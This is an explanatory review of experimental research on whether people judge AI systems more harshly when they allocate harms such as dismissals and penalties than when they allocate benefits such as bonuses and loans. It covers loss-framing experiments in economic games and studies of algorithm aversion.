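# Do people judge AI more harshly for allocating harms than for allocating benefits?

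## What exactly is being compared?

Employers, banks, universities and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who receives something good and who bears something bad. Benefit allocation means choosing who gets something good, such as a bonus, a loan, a kidney or a school place, and harm allocation means choosing who bears something bad, such as losing a job, paying a penalty, losing part of a welfare payment or running a physical risk. Psychologists, computer scientists and management scholars have run many experiments on how people judge such systems. This work bears on whether people hold an AI to a stricter standard when it allocates harms than when it allocates benefits, and whether that difference is larger than the one they apply to human decision makers.

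Both halves of the pair have counterparts in working life. IBM uses algorithms to recommend raises, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Firms increasingly use AI to monitor and evaluate staff* (2026). *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) describes a lawsuit over Meta's plan to lay off about 8,000 people. The plaintiffs claim that Meta used internal AI systems, activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to help choose whom to lay off, and that employees on medical or parental leave could not earn the scores that counted. Meta answered that people, not AI, made the decisions. A judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026).

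Firms seem more willing to automate rewards than punishments. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 23% worked at firms with software for rewarding good performance, and 14% at firms with software for sanctioning poor performance. Not all of this software uses AI. The gap is also weak evidence about attitudes, since regulation or negotiations with staff could explain it as easily as workers' dislike of automated punishment.

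### Three claims and the design that separates them

If employees in a survey rate the dismissal system well below the bonus system, that alone is little evidence about how they judge AI. They might rate a human manager's dismissals well below the same manager's bonuses too, because people dislike harms more than benefits whoever decides. (Some of that dislike may come from the do-no-harm principle, a reluctance to harm some people in order to help others even when the help outweighs the harm.) Employees might also dislike AI decisions of any kind, and so rate both systems below a human manager by the same amount. They hold AI to a special standard for allocating harms only if they rate it further below the human manager for dismissals than for bonuses, which they might not do even if they strongly dislike both harms and AI decisions.

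Researchers need four groups of participants to tell the claims apart. One group reads that a human manager awarded a bonus, and another that an AI awarded the same bonus. The third reads that a human manager dismissed a worker, and the fourth that an AI dismissed the same worker on the same grounds. Everyone then rates the decision, say from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Researchers call this a two-by-two design because it crosses two decision makers with two kinds of decision. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues took the same approach to study how consumers respond when either an algorithm or a human accepts or rejects their application to a company.

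Such a design measures the AI penalty, which is how much lower people rate a decision made by an AI than the same decision made by a human. The penalty is negative if people rate the AI's decision higher. It differs from algorithm aversion, which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes as resistance to relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgment, because people can show an AI penalty whether or not the AI decides better than the human.

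Suppose participants rate the human manager 5.5 for the bonus and 3.5 for the dismissal. The table shows these ratings alongside two possible results for the AI.

| | Bonus | Dismissal | Drop from bonus to dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| AI, pattern A | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AI penalty, pattern A | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| AI, pattern B | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| AI penalty, pattern B | 0.5 | 0 | |

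In both patterns people rate the AI's dismissal below its bonus, and a newspaper could report either one under the headline that people dislike AI dismissals. But pattern A supports the claim of an extra penalty and pattern B contradicts it. In A the AI loses half a point to the human on bonuses and a full point on dismissals. In B it loses half a point on bonuses and nothing on dismissals, so people are, if anything, more forgiving of the AI relative to the human once the news is bad. The calculation is a difference between two differences:

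extra penalty = (human harm − AI harm) − (human benefit − AI benefit)

Pattern A gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and pattern B gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Subtracting the drops in the right-hand column gives the same figures (2.5 − 2.0 and 1.5 − 2.0). Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. If the AI had scored 5.0 and 3.0, the penalty would have been half a point in both columns and the interaction would have been zero. The scores would then reflect a dislike of harms plus a dislike of AI, with no extra penalty for the combination.

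A study must compare AI with human decisions, for both harms and benefits, to answer the question. An experiment that shows people only AI decisions, some beneficial and some harmful, cannot separate an extra penalty for AI from the ordinary dislike of harms. An experiment about dismissals alone can find a large AI penalty, but it cannot show whether the penalty would be just as large for bonuses. Many studies have one of these gaps, so they can support only part of the argument.

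Even the full design has a weakness in its rating scale. Comparing the ratings assumes that the step from 3.5 to 2.5 is twice the size of the step from 5.5 to 5.0, and nobody knows whether participants use the numbers that way. The scale also has a floor, so someone who already gives the human's dismissal a 1 can't rate the AI any lower. If enough participants do this, the ratings will hide a real extra penalty. Small interactions are therefore weaker evidence than large ones, and a result is more convincing when it recurs on several different measures.

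The word "harm" also needs careful definition. An AI that hands out bonuses leaves some people without one, and an AI that picks people for dismissal lets everyone else keep their jobs. Some experiments vary what the AI hands out, such as bonuses or dismissals. Others keep the task the same and vary the outcome for one person, such as whether a bank approves or refuses a loan. A refused loan is an adverse decision, a term that also covers removing or reducing something and imposing a penalty. But the applicant ends up where they started, while a dismissed worker ends up worse off, and people may react to the two quite differently. Bonuses and dismissals also differ in size, since a job is worth more than most bonuses, so a careful experimenter tries to match the stakes.

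### Recipient, citizen, delegator

*The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021), a review of research on automated decisions in the workplace, distinguishes between decision makers, the people a decision targets, and third parties who only observe its effects. A similar distinction works outside the workplace.

A recipient is the person the decision is about, such as an employee who gets a bonus or a dismissal letter. Recipients have something to gain or lose, so their judgment of whether a decision was fair may partly reflect whether it went their way. To prevent this, the credit-rating study *I think this is fair* (2025) had participants take the role of people subject to the system's decisions, but did not tell them which decision applied to them. That precaution can be wrong for comparing harms and benefits, because researchers sometimes want to measure how recipients react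 to a refusal.

Researchers ask people in the role of citizen whether AI should make a kind of decision that may not affect them. For example, they might ask whether it would be acceptable for a tax office to let an AI select people for a penalty. Citizens judge a policy, often before any particular decision has been made, and self-interest matters less. A citizen who approves of automated penalties in general may still be furious to receive one.

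The remaining position belongs to the person who chooses whether to delegate, such as a manager who can draw up the dismissal list or leave it to software. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, ran three experiments in which handing a decision to an algorithm meant giving up control in exchange for a better outcome. If 45 of 100 managers would leave bonuses to an AI and only 30 would leave dismissals to it (again invented figures), the difference of 15 already includes a comparison with human decision makers, because the human was the alternative each time. But managers may also have a motive that people in the other positions lack. They may hand over the dismissals to escape blame, or keep them out of a sense of duty, and neither reason need reflect an opinion about how well the AI decides.

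### What the studies measure

Fairness is one of the most common measures. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies and describes four dimensions of fairness that researchers had borrowed from the study of justice in organisations. Distributive fairness concerns whether the right people got the bonus, by a standard of equality, merit or need. Procedural fairness concerns how the decision is made, for instance whether the criteria are consistent and whether anyone can reverse a mistake. Informational fairness depends on whether people get an explanation. Interpersonal fairness, as the review applies it to algorithms, requires the system not to use protected data and to respect privacy. The complaint against Meta objects to the outcome, meaning who ended up on the list, and to the procedure, which used scores that it says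 a person on leave could not earn.

Few studies measure all of these separately. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, seven used a single question, such as how fair the decision seemed, answered on a five- or seven-point scale. Another 16 adapted questionnaires that psychologists had written for human decision makers, and the review found no validated scale made for algorithms that covered the several dimensions of fairness. Some more recent work separates them better, such as *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), which collected separate ratings of procedural, distributional, interpersonal and general fairness for hiring and bail decisions. Two experiments on "fairness" can disagree because participants in one were thinking about the outcome and participants in the other about the procedure.

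Acceptance is a looser measure. It may mean that a recipient would go along with a decision without appealing, or that a citizen would allow the system to operate. A person can easily do one without the other, as when a worker accepts losing a bonus this year but still votes to get rid of the software.

A higher blame score is worse for the decision-maker, so an AI penalty appears as more blame rather than less approval. Researchers can measure blame by asking about it or by letting people act on it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) did both. Evaluators could spend up to 20 of their 70 points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. They then divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, which in some cases was an AI, on a scale from 0 (all with the decision-maker) to 100 (all with the adviser). Punishment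 always fell on a human, since an AI has no earnings to lose. Blame also has no obvious counterpart for benefits, so a study that doesn't also ask about praise or credit covers only the harm side of the comparison.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision maker has the right to decide and that others should accept its decisions. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, draw on two older accounts. The sociologist Mark Suchman ties legitimacy to conduct that seems "desirable, proper, or appropriate" under shared norms, while the psychologist Tom Tyler ties it more narrowly to a felt obligation to obey an authority regardless of personal gain. Martin and Waldman treat legitimacy as distinct from fairness and trust, and the dismissal case shows why one might. An employee could accept that the AI picked the same names a careful manager would have picked,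 and so call the result fair, but still deny that software has the right to dismiss anyone. The paper's "legitimacy penalty" is different from the AI penalty. It is the legitimacy an algorithmic decision loses when some condition is present or absent, such as the use of race as an input, and it doesn't require a comparison with a human decision maker.

People can also apply a stricter standard by setting a higher legitimacy threshold, which is the minimum accuracy, explanation, human involvement or right of appeal they require before accepting a decision maker. Someone might let an AI award bonuses if it is usually right, but require it to explain every dismissal it proposes and require a manager to hear appeals. Thresholds can differ even when ratings are the same, since people might rate two systems 4 out of 7 as currently designed but demand very different changes before allowing either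 to be used.

### Vignettes, money and choices between pairs

Much of the evidence comes from experiments inside surveys. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes how researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a survey, so that a difference between the groups reflects the difference between the versions, plus random noise. The versions are often vignettes, which *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) defines as short, systematically varied descriptions of a situation or person. For the two-by-two design, a researcher can write one paragraph about a worker and vary two phrases, using either "your manager" or "an AI system" and either "a bonus" or "a dismissal". Martin and Waldman used a factorial version, which varies several features at once to compare how much each one matters.

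A conjoint experiment goes further by asking respondents to choose between two options shown side by side, then repeat the task with new pairs. The options' features vary at random. In EGAP's example, researchers studying immigration showed each respondent five pairs of immigrant profiles that varied in nine attributes, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7 as well as a choice. The same method would suit a study of legitimacy thresholds, with profiles of decision systems that differ in accuracy, explanation, human review and the kind of decision they make, because it makes people trade one safeguard against another.

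In an incentivised experiment, participants' answers affect how much money someone ends up with, as they did for the evaluators who paid to punish. A flat fee for taking part does not make an experiment incentivised. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) examined 97 papers in which paid online workers made decisions with help from an AI. Of the 88 that described components of their payment scheme, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. Kaur and colleagues warn that participants can become motivated by the payment rather than by the stakes of the imagined decision. Even with real money involved, winning or losing a few pounds in a game is far less serious than a dismissal.

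Vignettes are even further from real decisions. EGAP cautions that survey results are not guaranteed to hold outside the survey, and *The future of artificial intelligence at work* raises the same concern about a field that relies heavily on imagined cases. The gap may also differ between harms and benefits, because it is probably easier to imagine being pleased with a bonus than to imagine losing one's income. Respondents also have to supply their own idea of "an AI" or "an algorithm", so participants in 2018 and 2026 who read the same sentence about an AI choosing whom to dismiss will have pictured very different machines.

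## Do people judge harms and benefits differently when a human allocates them?

Most experiments suggest that people want harms shared more fairly than benefits, even when no AI is involved. The difference is usually small, and in some experiments people behave more selfishly over losses than over gains. To show that people hold AI to a special standard for harms, a study would have to find a larger difference between harms and benefits for AI than for humans.

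### Loss aversion and the do-no-harm principle

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people make decisions. What counts as a loss depends on where a person starts. An employee who receives an unexpected £600 bonus has gained £600, while one who had been promised £1,000 may feel £400 poorer. Researchers use loss framing to study this. For example, they might give one group £6 and another £10, then take back £4 from the second group. Both groups end up with £6, but only the second has lost money.

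Loss aversion is less universal than popular accounts suggest. *Prosocial Gains and Losses* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites studies that found no loss aversion for small and medium losses, and others suggesting that losses mainly make people more attentive to the task. *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses* (Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez, 2024) measured loss aversion by asking people the lowest price at which they would sell a mug they owned and the highest price they would pay for the same mug. The score is the selling price divided by the buying price, so someone who wants £6 for the mug but would pay only £3 scores 2. About half of the participants were loss averse by this measure.

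People who follow the do-no-harm principle may refuse to cause a loss even if others would gain more. In *Blind justice*, Baron (1995) tested this with hypothetical scenarios. In one about the incomes of two groups of farmers, participants would not impose a loss on one group, although they judged that loss to be smaller than the harm of doing nothing. Some participants also refused to lower the cure rate for one group of AIDS patients to raise another group's rate by more.

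In the AIDS scenario, some participants still refused even when nobody could know which group a patient belonged to. Suppose, using invented figures, that two groups of equal size each have a 50% cure rate, and that a change in treatment would lower the rate to 40% in one and raise it to 70% in the other. A patient who can't know their group would see their chance of a cure rise from 50% to 55%, so every patient would have a reason to want the change. Baron found similar resistance to a vaccine that would reduce deaths in one group but cause more deaths from side effects in another. He argued that such choices went against what participants would call the best overall outcome, which would make the principle a bias, though it may also be defensible as a rule.

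Loss aversion and the do-no-harm principle can push an allocator toward opposite choices. When a manager has to split a £10,000 budget cut with a colleague, rather than a £10,000 windfall, loss aversion gives the manager a stronger reason to protect their own department, but the do-no-harm principle also gives them a stronger reason not to push the cut onto the colleague.

People's sense of a fair division also depends on what they think they are dividing. In one experiment, participants read about five business partners who had earned different amounts selling plants at a flea market and still had to pay the costs of the business. Some participants said how the partners should divide the costs, and others said how they should divide the net result, which was a profit in some versions and a loss in others. Participants divided negative outcomes differently from positive ones, and costs differently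 from net losses.

Splitting costs equally can leave people with very different amounts than splitting profits equally. Suppose the partners earned £10, £20, £30, £40 and £50, and the costs came to £100. If they split the costs equally, each pays £20, so the first partner loses £10 and the last makes £30. If they split the £50 profit equally, each receives £10. Someone who believes in equal shares could support either arrangement. An employer could likewise describe the same pay decision as dividing a cut or dividing the remaining budget, and staff might apply different standards of fairness to each description.

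### Sharing a loss in the laboratory

Economists often study fairness with two games. In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) decides how to split a sum such as £10, and the recipient has to accept whatever is left. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split and the recipient can reject it, in which case neither player gets anything.

Researchers can turn either game into one about losses by giving each player £10 and telling them that they must pay back £10 between them. If the dictator pays £3 and the recipient pays £7, they finish with £7 and £3, just as they would if the dictator had kept £7 of a £10 gain. In the ultimatum version, a rejection costs each player their whole £10. The gain and loss versions therefore have the same possible final payoffs, so any change in behaviour must come from the framing.

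In *Gain and loss ultimatums*, Buchan, Croson and colleagues (2005) had the same people play the ultimatum game with both gains and losses, first in the United States and then in the United States, China and Japan. When the players were sharing a loss, proposers offered more and recipients demanded more. The proposers may have cared more about fairness or expected recipients to be harder to satisfy.

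Leliveld, van Beest and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the influence of outcome valence in bargaining*, designed an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. Each of 100 students at Leiden University proposed how to divide 100 chips, worth 8 cents each, between themselves and a recipient. If the recipient rejected the proposal, some proposers would keep only 10% of the share they had proposed for themselves, while the recipient would keep 90% of theirs. For the other proposers, the percentages were reversed, so the recipient would lose most of their share by rejecting. The table shows the average number of chips that proposers left to the recipient.

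| | Sharing a gain | Sharing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient can reject cheaply | 47.44 | 46.24 |
| Recipient can hardly afford to reject | 33.73 | 46.04 |

When sharing a gain, proposers were almost fair to recipients who could hurt them by rejecting the offer, and much less generous to those who couldn't. When sharing a loss, they left about 46 chips to each kind of recipient. Fear of rejection can't explain their generosity to the weak recipients. Proposers who shared a loss also said that fairness had mattered more to them and self-interest less, although they answered these questions after making their offers and may have been justifying what they had done. Each condition had only about 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The weak recipient is the more relevant one for decisions about dismissals and welfare cuts, since the person affected can rarely punish the decision-maker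 for an unfair choice.

Recipients also react more strongly to unfairness over losses than over gains. Zhou and Wu (2011), in *Sharing losses and sharing gains*, ran three experiments with a version of the ultimatum game. Recipients generally rejected unfair offers more often when sharing a loss, and rated them as more unfair than equivalent offers about a gain. Participants also tended to associate loss with "unfair" and gain with "fair", and those with a stronger association rejected more offers. This suggests that people may be somewhat suspicious of an adverse decision before they know anything about how the allocator reached it.

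### Small effects across 33 studies

*Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) combined 114 estimates from 33 studies, with 6,951 observations in total. In its overview of individual studies, 21 comparisons found significantly more generous offers or higher demands when people divided losses rather than gains, 3 found the reverse, and 14 found no significant difference.

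| | What the studies measured | Average over losses | Average over gains, from earlier reviews | Effect of losses within studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | Share left to the recipient | 39% | 28% | 0.18 |
| Proposers | Share offered to the recipient | 48% | 40% | 0.13 |
| Recipients | Smallest share they would accept | 36% | Not available | 0.39 |

The last column is in standard deviations, and a positive figure means people were more generous or more demanding over losses. If dictators' offers have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.18 is less than four points, much smaller than the 11-point gap between the two averages for dictators. The last column is the better guide because it compares groups within the same study, while the averages compare different people in different laboratories.

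The effect for proposers just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it became significant once Cochard and Flage accounted for an unusual procedure in some experiments. Researchers worry that participants don't mind losing money they received ten minutes earlier, so a few had paid people weeks in advance so that they would think of the money as their own. When researchers did this only in the loss condition, the pattern tended to reverse, and people became less generous over losses.

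That could mean real losses bring out selfishness and the usual laboratory losses are too artificial. Cochard and Flage suspect that the procedure explains the result instead. Participants in the loss condition had to visit the laboratory twice for the same money, which may have annoyed them, and they had weeks to plan how to avoid paying. In experiments that paid both groups in advance, people were again more generous when sharing losses. But few researchers have used this method, and it is still unclear how people share money they truly regard as theirs.

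Some experiments avoid the problem by having people divide something unpleasant, such as time spent waiting in the laboratory or a series of electric shocks. Participants divided these real losses in roughly the same proportions as losses of money, which is some evidence that the results do not depend on using the experimenter's money. However, an hour's wait or a few shocks is much less serious than losing a job.

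The effects were larger and more consistent across studies for recipients than for allocators. Recipients' results are also a better guide to how people might react to an AI's decisions, because most people will be on the receiving end of them. Suppose an experiment found that people object more to an AI's unfair penalty than to its equally unfair bonus, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This would be weak evidence that people hold AI to a special standard, because recipients already show a difference of roughly that size towards human proposers. The comparison is rough, since a fairness rating and the smallest share someone will accept are different measures.

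### When will a dictator share a loss equally?

Cochard and Flage use a model in which people care about their own money and dislike inequality. It extends a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. In it, *w* is the sum at stake and *x* is the amount the recipient ends up with, from nothing to half of *w*. β (beta) measures how much the dictator dislikes being ahead. A β of 0.45 means that each pound of advantage over the recipient bothers the dictator as much as losing 45 pence.

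In the gain version, the dictator keeps *w* − *x* and is ahead by *w* − 2*x*. The dictator's satisfaction, which economists call utility, is therefore:

utility over gains = (w − x) − β(w − 2x) = (1 − β)w + (2β − 1)x

Giving the recipient another pound costs the dictator £1 but narrows the gap between them by £2. This is worth doing only if 2β is greater than 1, so the dictator splits the money equally if β is greater than 1/2 and otherwise gives nothing.

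The loss version needs two more quantities. Loss aversion, θ (theta), multiplies the pain of the dictator's own loss, and ρ (rho) is the extra weight that people put on inequality when they are sharing a loss. Both are at least 1. Each player starts with *w*, so if the recipient ends up with *x*, the dictator must have paid *x* of the shared loss. The dictator is still ahead by *w* − 2*x*, which gives:

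utility over losses = −θx − ρβ(w − 2x) = (2ρβ − θ)x − ρβw

Sparing the recipient another pound now lowers the dictator's utility by θ and raises it by 2ρβ, so the dictator shares the loss equally if β is greater than θ/(2ρ). This threshold depends only on the ratio of θ to ρ. If the two are equal, the threshold stays at 1/2 and the framing makes no difference.

The table compares two levels of loss aversion for a dictator with a β of 0.45 and a ρ of 1.5, when £10 is at stake.

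| | β needed for an equal split | Utility if the recipient ends up with nothing | Utility of an equal split | Dictator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.50 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Keeps the whole gain |
| Loss, θ = 1.2 | 0.40 | −6.75 | −6.0 | Shares the loss equally |
| Loss, θ = 2 | 0.67 | −6.75 | −10.0 | Passes on the whole loss |

The same person would keep all of a gain. They would share a loss equally if mildly loss averse, but make the recipient bear all of it if strongly loss averse. Dictators in the experiments were on average more generous over losses, so Cochard and Flage conclude that the extra dislike of inequality usually outweighs loss aversion. The average effect might be small because, in the model, only dictators whose β lies between 0.40 and 0.50 change their behaviour when the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

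Recipients in the ultimatum game face a similar trade-off, except that they usually dislike being behind. If α (alpha) measures that dislike, the smallest amount a recipient will accept is:

smallest acceptable amount = αw / (θ/ρ + 2α)

In the gain version, θ/ρ is replaced by 1, so with an α of 1 and £10 at stake, a recipient insists on at least £3.33. When sharing a loss, the same recipient insists on ending up with at least £3.57 if θ is 1.2 and ρ is 1.5, but would accept £3.00 if θ is 2 and ρ is still 1.5. Rejecting an offer to share a loss makes both players equal but leaves them with the largest possible loss, so it appeals most to people who mind unfairness more than losing money. Fehr and Schmidt's model assumes that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and Cochard and Flage think this is why losses affected recipients more than dictators.

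The model organises these results better than it predicts them. Under the model, people can become more generous or more selfish over losses, depending on whether ρ or θ is larger. Cochard and Flage infer which is larger from the behaviour they are trying to explain. A stronger test would measure ρ and θ separately and then predict what each person does.

### Experiments in which losses make people more selfish

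Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez came closer to such a test and found the opposite pattern. They ran 22 dictator games with 305 students at the University of Birmingham and then with a representative sample of 348 people from the UK. The dictator had two options in each game. In one game about gains, the dictator could take £10 and leave the recipient nothing, or choose £7 for each of them. In the matching game about losses, the dictator could lose nothing while the recipient lost £10, or choose a loss of £3 each. In both games, the dictator could give up £3 to make the recipient £7 better off.

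Across the games, participants generally needed better terms to choose equality when dividing losses than when dividing gains. In the representative sample, they were about 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to choose the equal option when it involved a loss. The students' average difference was close to zero because losses made them more likely to choose equality when it did little for the recipient and less likely when it did a lot. Loss aversion can't easily explain the whole pattern, since it was more common among the students, who showed the weaker shift towards selfishness.

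Cochard and Flage left two-option games like these out of their meta-analysis, so their averages do not reflect this evidence. The exclusion is understandable, because in most of these games the equal choice also changes the total loss, and participants have to weigh efficiency as well as fairness. In the standard game, the total is the same however the players divide it. But real allocators often face choices that change the total, as when a firm can avoid one dismissal by cutting everyone's hours. A finding that holds only when the total is fixed would be of little use for understanding their decisions.

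Research outside these games also finds that people act more selfishly when they face losses. Feng and colleagues review experiments in which people were more willing to cheat to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Leliveld and colleagues mention negotiations over several issues at once, in which people facing losses demanded more and conceded less. They suggest that these negotiators didn't know how much their demands hurt the other side, whereas players in an ultimatum game can see this exactly. If that is right, people may be most careful about harms when they can see who is harmed.

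To reconcile the evidence, Feng and colleagues propose that losses strengthen whatever response comes to a person most readily, whether generous or selfish. They cite research in which cooperative people cooperated more over losses and self-interested people cooperated less. Giving participants more time to think, or reminding them of the financial consequences, weakened the effect of losses. But the proposal could fit almost any result unless researchers establish in advance which response comes most readily, and they acknowledge that the studies they cite did not directly test their proposal.

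### Allocators with nothing to lose

Most of these games are a poor model of an AI because the allocator is dividing money between themselves and the recipient. A dictator who spares the recipient a pound loses that pound. An AI that selects people for dismissal does not risk its own job, and neither do many of the human managers it might replace. The organisation that uses it may still profit from the decision. In the model above, an allocator without a stake would have no loss of their own for θ to magnify, which removes the main reason to expect more selfishness over losses.

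Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, asked 288 people in New York City parks to choose scholarships for 100 students they would never meet. In one question, 86% preferred to give every student $2,400 rather than give 33 students $2,500, 66 students $2,400 and the last student nothing, although the second option was worth $900 more in total. Evidently, people can care a good deal about one person who gets nothing when their own money isn't involved. But the students all started without a scholarship, so nobody in the survey had to impose a loss.

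Two other sets of researchers asked people without a stake to judge gains and losses. In an experiment by Leliveld and colleagues, 76 students read about a proposer who offered a 70–30 split in his own favour. The students rated how acceptable the offer was from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable. They gave it 5.56 when the players were sharing a gain and 4.72 when the players were sharing a loss. In another experiment, with 77 students, the same unfair offer brought fairness to mind more readily when it concerned a loss, as measured by how many word fragments participants completed with words such as "unjust" or "honest".

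Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez found a different pattern when they asked their participants, as impartial spectators, to rate dictators from −50 (extremely bad) to +50 (extremely good). Participants condemned the unequal choice about equally whether it involved a gain or a loss, but they praised the equal choice more when it involved a gain.

The studies differ in ways that might explain this. Leliveld and colleagues showed each student only one version of a moderately unfair offer, while Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez had every participant rate both gains and losses. In the second study, the unequal options left the recipient with the worst possible outcome. People who see both versions may notice that they are equivalent and try to judge them consistently, and an extreme choice may attract heavy blame however it is framed. The second study was much larger and found the same pattern in both of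 its samples. Its results suggest that people don't blame a human more for allocating harms unfairly than for allocating benefits unfairly, but they give less credit for allocating harms fairly than for allocating benefits fairly.

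## Do people object to AI as an allocator whatever it hands out?

People often prefer a human decision-maker to an AI even when the outcome is good. The preference is strong in hypothetical life-and-death cases. It is much weaker when the AI only divides money, and in some experiments most people choose the AI. Any extra objection to AI allocating harms should be measured against this general preference for humans.

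### Decisions about life and death

The best-known evidence comes from *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), which reports nine online studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make it. The table shows the average ratings from several of the studies.

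| Decision | Human | Machine | AI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery, child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Risky surgery, child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Same strike, compassion not mentioned | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.12 |

In the scenario used in the surgery studies, a car has hit a child and probably left him paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. A doctor or a computer system decides to operate. People preferred the doctor even when the child recovered, so a bad result can't be the only reason for their preference.

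The penalty was 0.18 points smaller in the surgery study where the child recovered than in the one where he died, but a difference in wording could explain almost all of that gap without any extra penalty for harm. Only the study in which the child died told participants that the doctor was capable of compassion and that the machine had none. When Bigman and Gray removed the same wording from their drone scenario without changing the outcome, the penalty fell by 0.16 points.

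Another drone study, with 459 participants, varied both the decision-maker and the outcome, as the question requires. An officer or a computer ordered a missile strike, which either missed a terrorist and killed four children, or killed him and slightly injured a few bystanders. Averaged over both outcomes, the penalty was 1.63 points. The reported statistics imply that the penalties for the two outcomes differed by about 0.3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112). The study therefore gives no good evidence of an extra penalty for harm, but it could easily have missed a small one.

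None of these good outcomes is a benefit allocation in the ordinary sense, and the successful strike still kills someone. The parole study comes closer, because a parole board decides who gets early release. The AI penalty in that study was one of the largest. But participants were probably also thinking about prisoners who would stay in jail and the victims of anyone released by mistake.

### Why people preferred the human

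Bigman and Gray argue that people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. They distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. Participants in the parole study rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and the human committee 3.88. For experience, the ratings were 1.20 and 3.70. In that study, these perceptions statistically accounted for part of the penalty. In both surgery studies, no significant penalty remained once Bigman and Gray took perceived agency and experience into account.

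This analysis can't show which came first, since disliking a machine's role may lead people to judge its mind more harshly. In a more direct test, the surgical computer had an expressive voice and described itself as able to feel emotions. Participants rated it as more capable of feeling than an emotionless version, but they found its role hardly more acceptable (2.43 versus 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that an apparently emotional machine also unsettles people, which may have cancelled out any gain in acceptance.

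More people chose the computer when it outperformed the doctor, at least when they could compare the two directly. When both succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% showed algorithm aversion, since they preferred a human with a clearly worse record.

When each participant read about only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. The computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and the doctor with a 75% success rate scored 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Loan applicants also usually deal with only one decision-maker, and may never learn how often the alternative makes mistakes. Improving a bank's system may therefore increase acceptance less than the side-by-side result suggests.

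These studies are from 2018 and concern imaginary systems such as HealthComp, but a newer study also found a preference for humans. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) gave nationally representative samples in six countries ten choices between a human and an algorithm, and a strong majority in every country preferred the human. Most of their scenarios also involved serious risks, so the results are poor evidence about benefits such as bonuses or school places.

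### An algorithm that redistributes earnings

The preference can reverse when money is at stake and no lives are in danger. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had participants, nearly all of them students, earn tokens through luck (winning a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). Each participant then saw a partner's earnings and chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens.

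The human had nothing to gain and had instructions to be fair. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people said how they would divide such earnings. If 76% of them would have left a difference in earnings alone, the algorithm left it alone with 76% probability. Participants knew that it relied on several hundred people's judgments, but not how it worked in detail.

Participants chose the algorithm over a human in 63.25% of cases. Chugunova and Luhan had expected participants to prefer it only if the human might be biased. To test this, they asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred and, in one version of the experiment, revealed the answers, because even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour one another. But participants chose the algorithm almost equally often in that version, in 63.89% of cases.

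Once participants had seen the decisions, they rated those made by humans higher than those made by AI. The difference was about a quarter of a point on seven-point scales for both fairness and satisfaction, after Chugunova and Luhan adjusted for the outcome. In a larger sample that included people who had no choice of decision-maker, the difference in fairness was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

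Inconsistency mattered far more. A decision that followed no recognisable principle of fairness lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points, whoever made it. The algorithm made 13% of its decisions this way, compared with 3% for the humans, because it dealt with the tokens from each task separately. Without adjusting for these mistakes, a researcher would overestimate how much people disliked the algorithm for being an algorithm.

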